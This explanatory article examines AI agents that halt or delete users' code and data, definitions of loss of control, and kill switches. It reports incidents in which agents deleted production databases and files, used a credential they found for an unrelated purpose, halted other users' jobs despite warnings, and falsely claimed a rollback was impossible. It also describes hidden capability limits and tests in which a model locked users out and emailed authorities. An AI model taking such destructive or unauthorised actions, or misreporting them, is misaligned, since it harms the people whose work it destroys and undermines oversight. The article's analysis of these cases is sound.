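# When an AI System Stops or Deletes a User's Code on Its Own Authority: Oversight or Loss of Control

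## What does it mean for an AI system to stop or delete work on its own authority?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call online services, whereas a simple chatbot only writes text. Companies now let agents work for hours at a time, often in the same computer systems where employees keep their code and data. There, an agent can stop a person's program, undo a change or erase a file within seconds, usually before anyone could object. Whether it should ever do so without asking, and who could authorize it, are partly questions of engineering and partly questions of law.

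Suppose a retailer has an agent preparing the morning's sales figures. At 2 a.m. the agent finds that a job (a program running unattended) is overwriting the shared table of customer orders, blanking several thousand names a minute. A colleague in another team started the job that evening and is now asleep. The agent can send a warning to her and the engineer on call, halt the job, restore the table, or delete the job's code so that the job does not start again at 3 a.m.

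The agent sees a column of blanks. It may not have seen the email in which the legal department asked the colleague to delete the personal details of customers who had requested it. If that email exists, the job is doing what it should, and stopping it would be a false halt, which means stopping or reversing work that was harmless.

### Halting, reversing, deleting

A halt stops a running program and leaves its code and data in place. It is the mildest way to intervene, since the colleague can start the job again in the morning. But a job that stops halfway may leave half the records in the new form and half in the old, and some jobs cannot pick up where they left off. A halt also does not restore the rows that are already blank. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an opinion article of October 2026, gives the example of an agent that has already passed a payment instruction to another system.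 Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and somebody has to find out whether the money has gone.

Reversal returns code or data to an earlier saved state and keeps the undone change on record. Programmers can do this for code with a version control system such as Git, which stores each saved version of a program with its author and date. Undoing a change normally adds a new version, so the colleague can read what the agent removed and put it back. Databases depend more on backups, which are copies that a company makes at intervals, such as every midnight. Restoring the midnight copy at two o'clock would bring back the names, but it would also delete every order that customers had placed since midnight, unless the agent first saved the current table.

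Deletion removes code or data, and it can be soft or permanent. Soft deletion hides or disables something for a fixed period, often some weeks, during which its owner can restore it. Permanent deletion leaves no copy outside the system's reach, so a backup that the agent can also erase does not protect against the agent. Version control holds only what somebody has saved to it. If the colleague wrote her code that afternoon and never saved it there, the only copy is on one machine. The same command can therefore be a soft deletion in one place and a permanent one in another, and it is impossible to tell which from the command alone.

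The harm from a deletion also depends on which system it happens in. Most software teams keep a test system, filled with copied or made-up data, apart from the production system that serves real customers. If a table is blanked in the test system, someone loses a few minutes. In production, the same action may affect every customer with an open order. The number of users, files or services an action affects is called its blast radius. The two systems can look nearly alike from the command line, with the same table names and commands. Engineers make them similar on purpose, because they learn little from a test if the test system behaves differently from the real one.

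### Access and authority

The agent can delete data only if the database accepts its commands. For this it usually uses an access token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a name and password. The database checks whether the token is valid and which operations it covers, but not what the program is for. Suppose an engineer at the retailer created a token last year for a maintenance script, gave it full rights because that was quicker, and left it in a configuration file. The agent finds the file while looking for the sales figures. It now has access, meaning that its credentials technically allow it to delete the order table, but nobody has given it the right to do so.

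Authority is the right to act, and a system has it when a person or body entitled to grant it has done so. Authority can be much narrower than access. In the Gulf News article's example, permission to review invoices need not include permission to release money. A system can also have authority without access. The retailer might state in writing that its agent may halt any job after midnight, but forget to supply the token the agent needs to do so. This can cause harm if the agent looks for a token elsewhere.

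Three parties have a claim to a say: the user, whose work is at stake; the operator, which deploys the AI system; and the provider, which makes or hosts it. The user is often also the person who gave the agent its task. In the night case, however, the user is the colleague, who has never dealt with the agent, and the analyst who gave it a task has no rights over her code. If anyone can authorise the agent to touch her job, it is presumably she or the retailer, as operator.

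Text phrased as an instruction does not necessarily carry authority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, describes prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database that the agent will read. These instructions can make the agent act against its user's intentions. A note in the order table reading "delete if corrupt" might come from the database team or from anyone else who can write to the table.

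*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research, similarly distinguishes an AI system's affordances from its permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the system's environment offers, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. The paper recommends that operators ask whether the task needs each affordance at all and keep permissions to the minimum the task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. These terms do not map exactly onto access and authority. The engineer who gave last year's token full rights did grant a permission, in the sense that the database honours it, but the database cannot determine whether the engineer was entitled to pass that permission to an AI agent.

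### Mistakes, decisions and enforcement

By morning the log contains one line: the job stopped at 02:14. At least three different histories could lie behind it.

The agent may have made a mistake while carrying out its task, such as taking a legitimate clean-up for damage, or mixing up two numbers when it meant to stop one of its own jobs. Given the right facts, it would have left the colleague's work alone. Bengio and colleagues class such failures under reliability, meaning how far a system functions as its developer or user intended, and they include faulty tool use as a category. They add that an agent's errors can do more harm than a chatbot's because people have fewer chances to step in before the errors have consequences.

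The model may also have decided to act against its user's wishes. Suppose it had processed the legal department's email, had recorded in its working notes that the colleague wanted the job to run, and halted the job even though no rule required it to interfere. Its reason might be well-meaning, such as keeping the company's data intact, or one nobody would endorse. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society more broadly. Speaking of a model's goals or decisions need not imply an inner life. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities, including deception, purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

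The agent may instead have been enforcing a rule. Suppose the retailer's database team had required any job that blanks more than a thousand rows a minute to stop until a person has looked at it, and had assigned the agent to stop such jobs. If the colleague finds the rule idiotic, her disagreement is with the people who wrote it, who can explain their reasons and change it. Such a rule can also come from a provider's terms of use or from a public authority.

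These cases call for different remedies, though public debate often treats them as one. Clearer labels on the production system help prevent mix-ups, but they don't stop a model from halting work it has every reason to think its user wants. Backups help with both, but they protect against a wilful model only if it can't reach them. A bad rule has to be amended, and the colleague it affects needs a way to complain. The cases can also overlap. An agent enforcing a sound rule can miscount the rows, so that its action is both enforcement and a mistake. The vaguer the rule, the more of the decision the model makes. If the rule is only "protect the shared data" and the agent deletes the colleague's code because of it, the database team authorised something, but it is debatable whether they authorised the deletion.

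An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat of such an incident has to find out whether the model lacked a fact or had it and acted against it. This is a reason to keep the category of a model's own decision, which some people would drop altogether. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Gary McGraw, a security researcher, objects to AI companies describing their models in misleadingly human terms, such as escaping or lying, when any harm goes back to how people built and deployed them. His objection is persuasive as a claim about responsibility, since somebody chose to connect the agent to the order table, but less persuasive as a reason to stop telling the cases apart.

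### What "loss of control" means

A person who arrives at work to find her code gone might say that the company has lost control of its AI. In the simplest sense, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's effective direction and people cannot readily bring it back under direction. Its opposite is oversight, in which accountable people can find out what a system does, stop or correct it, and set its limits. However, policy documents define loss of control in several ways, and whether an event like the one at the retailer could count depends on the definition.

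Four of these documents matter most here. The first is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientific survey introduced earlier. The second is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission invites providers to sign as a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. One of its three chapters covers safety and security for the most advanced models, and the Future of Life Institute reproduces it on its *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The third is California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the developers of such models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the law in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. The fourth is *AI Loss of Control Risk* by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), which provides a definition written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

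| Document | Operative words | Act or state | How many systems | Can people recover control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "outside of anyone's control" | A lasting state | One or more | Only at extreme cost, or never |
| EU code, Future of Life Institute copy | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | A lost ability, for however long | One is enough | Possibly; the definition does not exclude it |
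| SB 53, AGORA copy | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Conduct in a single incident | One is enough | No bearing; the test is the harm |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" | A state, so far hypothetical | One is enough | Not while the state lasts |

The Safety Report's definition of loss of control is the most demanding. Bengio and colleagues explicitly distinguish loss of control from the unintended behaviour of present systems. For it to occur, they write, a system would need capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts this definition because, on its reading, the definition covers only catastrophic and existential cases.

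A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines loss of control much more broadly. Its definition, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", operates beyond its intended scope, or does any of several other things. Because "or" joins the items, one deviation seems to be enough. The definition ends with a reference to harm to humanity, but on the natural reading those words qualify only the last item, unpredictable behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, notes that if the term is used broadly, even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail has produced a loss-of-control event. A policy practitioner interviewed for that paper called the concept "poorly defined to date", and the paper treats loss of control as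 a matter of degree, varying in severity and in how it unfolds over time.

The EU wording lies between these poles, and its scope depends heavily on the word "reliably". Stix and colleagues argue that it would cover a coding agent that wiped a production database against explicit instructions, since the user could not reliably direct the agent, whereas the 2025 edition of the Safety Report would exclude the same event because regaining control was simple. That reading takes the EU sentence by itself, but the code's drafters were listing systemic risks. The essential characteristics of a systemic risk, as they define it, include a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale, so the loss of one retailer's order table is unlikely to qualify.

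California's legislators did not define "loss of control," but they used the phrase, or something close to it, in two operative provisions with different thresholds. A model's evasion of its developer's or user's control counts as a "catastrophic risk" only if a single incident could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage. "Loss of control" itself is listed as a critical safety incident, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law counts intangible property as property, so destroyed data could perhaps contribute to the billion dollars. An agent that erased a company's records would meet neither test if it hurt nobody and the damage stayed below that sum.

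Of the four, only the Safety Report refers to "one or more" systems. The plural matters when agents divide work among themselves, because an error can pass from one to the next even if no single agent has escaped human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise allows for scenarios with one system or many, accidental or intentional, and includes those in which people passively cede control. Bengio and colleagues exclude passive loss of control, in which reliance on AI erodes human control, from their section on loss of control. A retailer could lose control this way without any dramatic incident if its agent halted a few jobs a week, was nearly always right, and after a year nobody read the log.

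Recovery is the most confusing of the differences, because the documents disagree about what has to be recovered. In the Safety Report, it is control of the AI. The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path" to regaining control, a phrase the Singapore document still uses. Stix and colleagues noted that this left open whether a very costly recovery would count, and the 2026 edition settles the point by including recoveries that are "extremely costly". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give two versions. Their summary says the operator can no longer revert "undesired and unintended outcomes", while their introduction says the operator can no longer revert "the system to a previous safe state". These versions give different answers when an agent permanently deletes a file, because that outcome can't be reverted even if an engineer switched the agent off a second later and has had full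 control of it ever since.

Stix and colleagues face the same problem in grading loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged 12 concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees: deviation, which is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which is containable but perhaps at great cost; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as their example. They put the border between deviation and bounded loss at about 1.4 billion dollars, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. One of their two measures is persistence, the difficulty of interrupting a harm in progress. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which does not include standing the fallen ones up again. An erasure that is over in a second would therefore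 count as barely persistent, even if the user could never recover the work.

### The kill switch, and its reverse

At the retailer, the AI can stop a person's work. Most public debate about such powers in 2026 has concerned people's power to stop an AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes kill switches as systems that organisations use to rapidly shut down processes they believe are contributing to a harmful event. In this debate, the process is the AI system itself. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the US congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to halt them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has told the BBC that such a switch may need to be mandatory.

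The two debates still share the difficulty of settling who decides on a stop. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, in Scientific American, treats both who would decide on an emergency stop and what it would involve as open questions. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* applies the first question to AI in a company's business software, where either the vendor or the company's own chief information officer might push the button. The article also raises the concern that an agent able to get out of its bounds might disable the switch. An agent with standing authority to halt whatever threatens the shared data could block a shutdown without getting out of its bounds, because it could treat the operator's shutdown command as another process to stop if nobody has excluded that case.

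## What happened when AI agents deleted or stopped work by mistake?

Most of the incidents that drew public attention look like mistakes. The agent was trying to do what its user had asked, and it would probably have left the files alone if it had identified them correctly. Much of the evidence comes from the people who lost the work, often in posts they wrote within a day or two of the loss.

### Two live databases

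In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs that users describe in ordinary language. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had told the agent to do nothing without permission. The agent later said that a database query had returned no results and that it had responded by running a command that makes a database's structure match the program's code. The command wiped records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies from the live database. Replit at that time let the agent develop the program directly against that database, so it did not have to search for a credential.

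The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

An AI agent erased the production database of PocketOS on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, the company's test system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting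 a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands to Railway. The request contained the number of the production volume and the instruction to delete it. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the volume was gone nine seconds later.

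The deletion also destroyed the backups that PocketOS knew about, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. That Saturday morning, firms had no record of the people who came to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment processor kept billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

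Crane's post is still the fullest account of the deletion, but it is out of date on the recovery. When he wrote it, more than 30 hours had passed and Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover anything. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces a message he had posted by the end of the weekend, saying that Railway had the data. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib's (2026) report for ABC News, Crane said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed the half hour but counted it from when the two men connected, so it is compatible with Crane's 30 hours. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer is running again with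 all its data.

So both companies agree that Railway restored the data, but it is less clear which copy it used. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, but also that the agent's request had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable, which suggests they may still have existed. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper gives the age of the copy Railway used. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* describes it only as "a more recent backup", so PocketOS may have lost whatever its customers entered in the hours before the deletion.

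Other Railway customers could not count on the same help. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer reported deleting the wrong volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and asked for any copy Railway might have. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the help PocketOS had received. A database command had destroyed this customer's tables but left the volume intact. The reply was that Railway could not undo individual database commands unless the customer had made backups.

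### One evaluation job and everyone else's

Mistaken halts are rarely reported, but the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), Anthropic's account of the model and its safety tests, describes one. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation, a test running on a shared server that was no longer producing useful results. The model did so in a way that took down all similar evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to avoid this. Anthropic describes the jobs as costly and the action as reckless. Even if no files are lost, a halted job may have to start again after hours of expensive computing.

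Before Anthropic let its staff widely use the first early version of the model on February 24, it held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic calls the finished model its best aligned by essentially every measure it has, but adds that the model's rare misaligned actions can be very concerning because it is so capable.

This incident is the hardest to class as a mistake, because the model had the warning and acted against it. But the model was still carrying out the researcher's request, and stopping the other jobs did not help with that request. It more likely chose its method carelessly than decided to work against the other users.

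### Two clean-up scripts

By August 2026, a developer named Sebastien Guillemot was annoyed by the temporary files that agents tend to leave behind. He asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a script that would give each agent its own folder within the standard temporary directory, /tmp, and empty that folder once the agent had finished. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Fable proposed extra code to detect agents that were still running, and Guillemot told it that the script was now far too complicated. Fable then started a fresh copy of itself, unasked, to look for flaws in the script. Anthropic's software around the model then flagged the script as risky and switched to less capable models, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8.

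Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would recognise dangerous targets, including the home directory, which holds a person's own files, and it did. But the cleanup step after the test used the same variable name as the test. That variable now held the location of the home directory, so the cleanup deleted files there and left /tmp untouched. Guillemot stopped the process too late to save his 700 GB data folder, which included a week's work. He had no daily backup, but he later recovered most of the data from Git, the package manager Nix and the logs of earlier sessions.

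Tom's Hardware suggests that switching models probably contributed, since Fable is the better programmer and might have noticed the reused name. That is plausible but a guess, and the agent that erased the PocketOS database was running Anthropic's flagship model of the time. Oddly, the safety measure responded to a risky script by changing the model, but the replacement could still delete everything in the home directory.

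The other clean-up went wrong because of a feature of Windows. In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent was to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went smoothly. The last required a new "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. An existing script could not refresh the old mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own clean-up script, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

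The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the developer's live files. The agent's script checked for junctions, but it checked only the linked folder itself and not the folders nested below it. It followed the links and deleted the files they pointed to. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, about 7,300 from the old mirror and 48,218 originals.

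The developer could not restore the files from Git, because the earlier versions it had stored were on the same disk and were deleted too. Git's index survived, so the developer could see thousands of file names but could not retrieve the files' contents. There was no copy on GitHub or a similar service. This account depends entirely on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. Readers suggested recovery software, but TechRadar does not report that any of it worked.

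The same discussions often mention two other cases. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused an outage in one of the company's cloud services, which Amazon attributed to user error in setting permissions. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost lecture notes to an AI agent.

### Instructions, access and surviving copies

| Case | Was there an instruction against the act? | Was the access wider than the task? | Did a copy survive out of reach? |
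|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, a code freeze | Yes, it included the live database | Yes, though the agent denied it |
| PocketOS | Only general rules, none about storage volumes | Yes, the token covered the whole account | Yes, at Railway, unknown to the customer |
| Mythos Preview | Yes, specific warnings | Yes, it included other users' jobs | The model halted jobs; the loss was computing time |
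| Guillemot | None reported, but the script's purpose was safe deletion | Yes, it included the home directory | In part, scattered over several places |
| 48,218 files | Yes, to leave the originals alone | Yes, through the links | None reported |

The instructions did little good, though for different reasons. The Replit agent ran a command during a freeze. The agent in the September case may well have been trying to follow its instructions, since it wrote a check to protect linked folders, but the check was wrong. Rewording the instruction would not have fixed that. Instructions given while the damage is happening can also fail. TechRadar reports that Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, tested an agent on a small practice inbox in February 2026 and then used it on her real one, where it deleted and archived hundreds of emails while she was telling it to stop.

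In all five cases the agent had more access than it needed, but it went looking for a credential only at PocketOS. In the other four, the extra access was part of the ordinary set-up, and the user may not have thought of it as access. Few people would say they had given an agent rights over their home directory, but an agent started under a user's own account gets those rights automatically.

How much people lost in the end depended mostly on whether a copy survived elsewhere. PocketOS had the most alarming deletion but got its data back, according to both companies. The developer in the September case, who lost a private project's files, seems to have recovered nothing.

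### Why a confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not read Railway's documentation, and that it had violated every principle in its instructions. Crane presented this as a written confession, and most of the press did too. PC Gamer concluded that the AI had known it was breaking its guidelines and "pressed ahead anyway".

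A language model composes such an answer as it does any other text, from the material in front of it. Here, the material was a record of the commands, a set of rules, and a question from someone who had just lost a database. The record shows what the agent did, but not why it produced one command rather than another, except for any reasoning the model wrote down at the time. An engineer who had never touched the system could write much the same confession from the same record. The question also encourages a contrite answer. Companies train models to give answers that people find satisfactory, and "there is no way to tell from this log" would not satisfy an owner whose customers are standing at a rental desk.

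The details of the PocketOS confession are also doubtful. The main rule it quotes forbids destructive Git commands that the user has not requested. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so the agent violated the purpose of that rule but not its wording. If the agent really had guessed that the volume belonged only to staging, the loss of production data was a mistake, not the knowing breach that PC Gamer described. The agent would still have deleted a volume without being asked, using a token meant for something else. The confession does not separate the wrong guess from the unrequested deletion, and it cannot show whether the agent had considered the risk to production before it acted.

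In the Replit case, the agent told Lemkin after the event that a rollback would not work. Lemkin was able to check this claim, and it was false. If an agent can be wrong about whether a rollback works, its account of its own motives deserves at least as much suspicion.

An agent's report of what it did is more useful than its explanation of why. In the September case, the agent stopped work, wrote "stop and read this" and described the damage, which the developer could check against what was left on the disk. Engineers can learn more about why an agent acted than Crane could from only the log and the agent's reply. They can rerun the model many times from just before the deletion and change one detail, such as labelling the volume as production, to see whether it still deletes. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes a test of destructive behaviour that resamples Claude Code sessions,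 and an analysis of the model's internal activity around destructive actions.

### Careless users or unsafe products?

Some readers of Crane's post blamed him, arguing that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". In the terms used earlier, the agent had access without authority, but it had access because somebody had left a powerful token in a file it could read. In a reply to another critic, quoted by PC Gamer, Crane conceded that the company's mistake was to have a production key on its computer. He did not accept that this excused the vendors, and compared himself to a driver who has paid for airbags and learns in the crash that the car has none.

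The case for blaming users is strongest where they had no backup. The September developer admitted to not using GitHub properly, and most of the more than 1,400 responses on Reddit were unsympathetic. Keeping a remote copy of code is cheap, has been normal practice for years, and protects against disk failures as well as an agent's mistakes. PocketOS could also have kept a copy of its database with another company. Users can take these steps without waiting for products to be redesigned.

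The evidence that the products were at fault is strongest for Railway. Anyone who deleted a volume by hand on Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make clear which kind to choose, and that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, but Abdelwahab lists separate tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project. These differ in how many of the customer's resources they give access to. Crane needed a token that could change a domain but not delete a volume, and the tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, don't make that distinction.

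Abdelwahab also partly blames agents themselves, writing that, unlike people, they often fail to distinguish production from staging. He has a point, but the customer who wrote to Railway on April 13 was a person who had picked the wrong volume, and it was deleted just as immediately. Cooper told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. But in Latent Space's *Railway*, an interview that spring, he said that an agent maintaining live systems without safe ways to copy data and test changes would eventually destroy a production database. If a hosting company expects this, it can hardly treat it as only the customer's problem.

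The agent's makers have said the least. Crane said that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands capable of destroying production environments. He also cited a December 2025 case in which a user told the agent to run nothing, the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands, and a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug. Crane chose this evidence to support his complaint, but Tom's Hardware had found no reply from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

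User carelessness alone doesn't explain the Mythos Preview incident. Anthropic both made and operated the model, the user was a researcher, and somebody had given the warning that critics say Crane should have given. The model still ended everyone's running jobs. Anthropic may have been careless in letting one request reach all of them, but that is a criticism of how the system was set up, and it applies equally to Replit and Railway. Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on a wrongly set permission, but if such a mistake is enough for an agent to cause an outage, the permission system is part of the explanation, whoever set the permission.

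Carelessness mainly explains why some of these losses were so hard to repair, not why a single wrong command could cause them. Either Crane or Railway alone could have prevented the PocketOS crisis, Crane by keeping an independent backup and Railway by applying its website's 48-hour delay to the API. Railway was better placed to do so, because one change on its side protects every customer, including those who don't know about the danger. It has since made that change. Abdelwahab's claim that the problem can no longer occur is true, at most, for deleted volumes. A customer, docrocket-mad, complained that Abdelwahab's article implied wider protection than Railway offers.

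None of these reports shows how often agents destroy work. They don't count the sessions in which an agent emptied the right folder, and journalists don't report small losses that Git reverses in a minute. In a survey by the security company Rubrik, cited by Information Age, 86 per cent of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders expected agents to outpace their organisation's safeguards within a year, but the survey didn't measure how often agents fail. To measure that, researchers have to give agents the same kinds of task many times under controlled conditions and count the destructive actions.

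## Have AI systems worked against their users on purpose?

In the incidents described so far, the agent was still working on its user's task when it did the damage. In 2026, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the models had deliberately worked against them without telling them. The June complaints were true, and concerned a rule that Anthropic had written. The November complaints concerned rules that Claude had apparently made up during long tasks, and people still dispute what happened.

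### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company reserved for vetted partners, but with extra safeguards. Most of these safeguards were visible to users. A classifier, a separate AI system that sorts requests, flagged those on subjects such as hacking or dangerous biology. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered the flagged requests, and the user saw a notice.

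Anthropic treated research on building large AI models differently. The company wrote in the system card that its limits on "frontier LLM development" would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable would keep answering, but less effectively. The limits covered the systems that feed data to a model in its first and largest phase of training, the software that spreads training across many chips, and chip design.

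Anthropic gave three examples of how it could do this. Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model processes it, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. A steering vector is a set of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, so a company can cheaply run a weaker variant beside the normal one. In the revised system card, Anthropic says early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and led to what it calls apparent distress. The company says the version it released did not increase that distress.

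Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could still have been large. If they sent as many requests as the average customer, around 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. AI laboratories probably send far more requests than average, which would make the share smaller.

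Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up AI development elsewhere. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's worry about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though the company called the severity of that risk uncertain. Anthropic also pointed out that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a critical essay that first tries to make the best case for the policy, notes that those terms are hard to enforce. AI researchers everywhere use Claude Code, so Anthropic cannot easily tell which sessions belong to a competitor. The hidden limits avoided this problem by targeting the subject of a request instead of its sender, but they could therefore also affect people who were not competing with Anthropic.

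Researchers objected within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected their reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the covert restriction appalling. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he described a model that becomes less intelligent without notice as "categorically misaligned AI". By Bengio and colleagues' definition, he is half right, because such a model conflicts with its user's intentions but does what its developer wants. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic kept using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies invoke safety to justify monopolies.

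Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the limits would hold back the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. As Anthropic described them, the limits should not have affected such work unless the system misjudged a request. But a cancer researcher had no way to check whether the system had misjudged one.

On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible. It told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In a statement to developers, which Willison (2026) reproduced on June 11, Anthropic said it had hidden the limits so that it could release Fable quickly with very few false positives. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand probing by users, while a hidden one can be narrower. Under the new policy, flagged requests would go to Opus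 4.8 with a notice, and programs that contact the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. The restriction on AI research stayed in place. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it, and Lambert welcomed the move to visible limits but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### Open refusal and hidden interference

The June limits were enforcement, since people at Anthropic wrote the rule and the model did not decide to hold anything back. Unlike with the limits on hacking and biology, users could not see when these limits were applied.

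A user who gets an open refusal can try another model, reword the request or complain that the classifier was wrong, but a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer doesn't know there is anything to complain about and may build on it. Suppose a university engineer asks for code to spread a training run over 500 chips, and gets code that runs but leaves half of them idle. She would probably look for the fault in her own set-up, and might pay for weeks of wasted computing or conclude that a good method does not work.

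Anthropic's reasons for secrecy are partly convincing. A determined customer can learn from each visible refusal where the limit lies and reword his request until the refusals stop, whereas hidden limits give him little to learn from. To withstand this rewording, a classifier with visible refusals must also flag many harmless requests near the limit. Anthropic warned Goldman that, with the change, users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

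But this comparison counts false positives without considering how much harm each one does. When a visible filter stops a researcher by mistake, the researcher loses a few minutes. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the hidden limits' mistakes, so nobody could have asked for a correction or verified the company's claim that there were few. Anthropic had at least announced the policy, but a paragraph in a 319-page document does not help users judge a particular answer. The secrecy also affected users whose answers were never limited. Once a provider has admitted to weakening some answers, any poor answer on the same subject looks suspicious, and this made the complaints in November harder to dismiss.

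### Tests in which a model overrode people

In Anthropic's tests of May 2025, Claude Opus 4 acted against users without a rule telling it to. The model's system card describes scenarios in which the user was involved in serious wrongdoing, the model had access to a command line, and its instructions contained a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". Under those conditions, the model frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. It took similar but somewhat milder actions when the instructions were subtler.

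In one test, the model managing information for a simulated drug company came across plans to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. The simulated user had asked a simple question only loosely related to those plans. Before the user could step in, the model emailed a report to two US government offices and copied in a news organisation. It had been instructed to follow its conscience even if that conflicted with routine procedures, so it is debatable whether it disobeyed anyone.

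Anthropic wrote that such an intervention might be appropriate in principle but could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information, as the agent at the imaginary retailer would.

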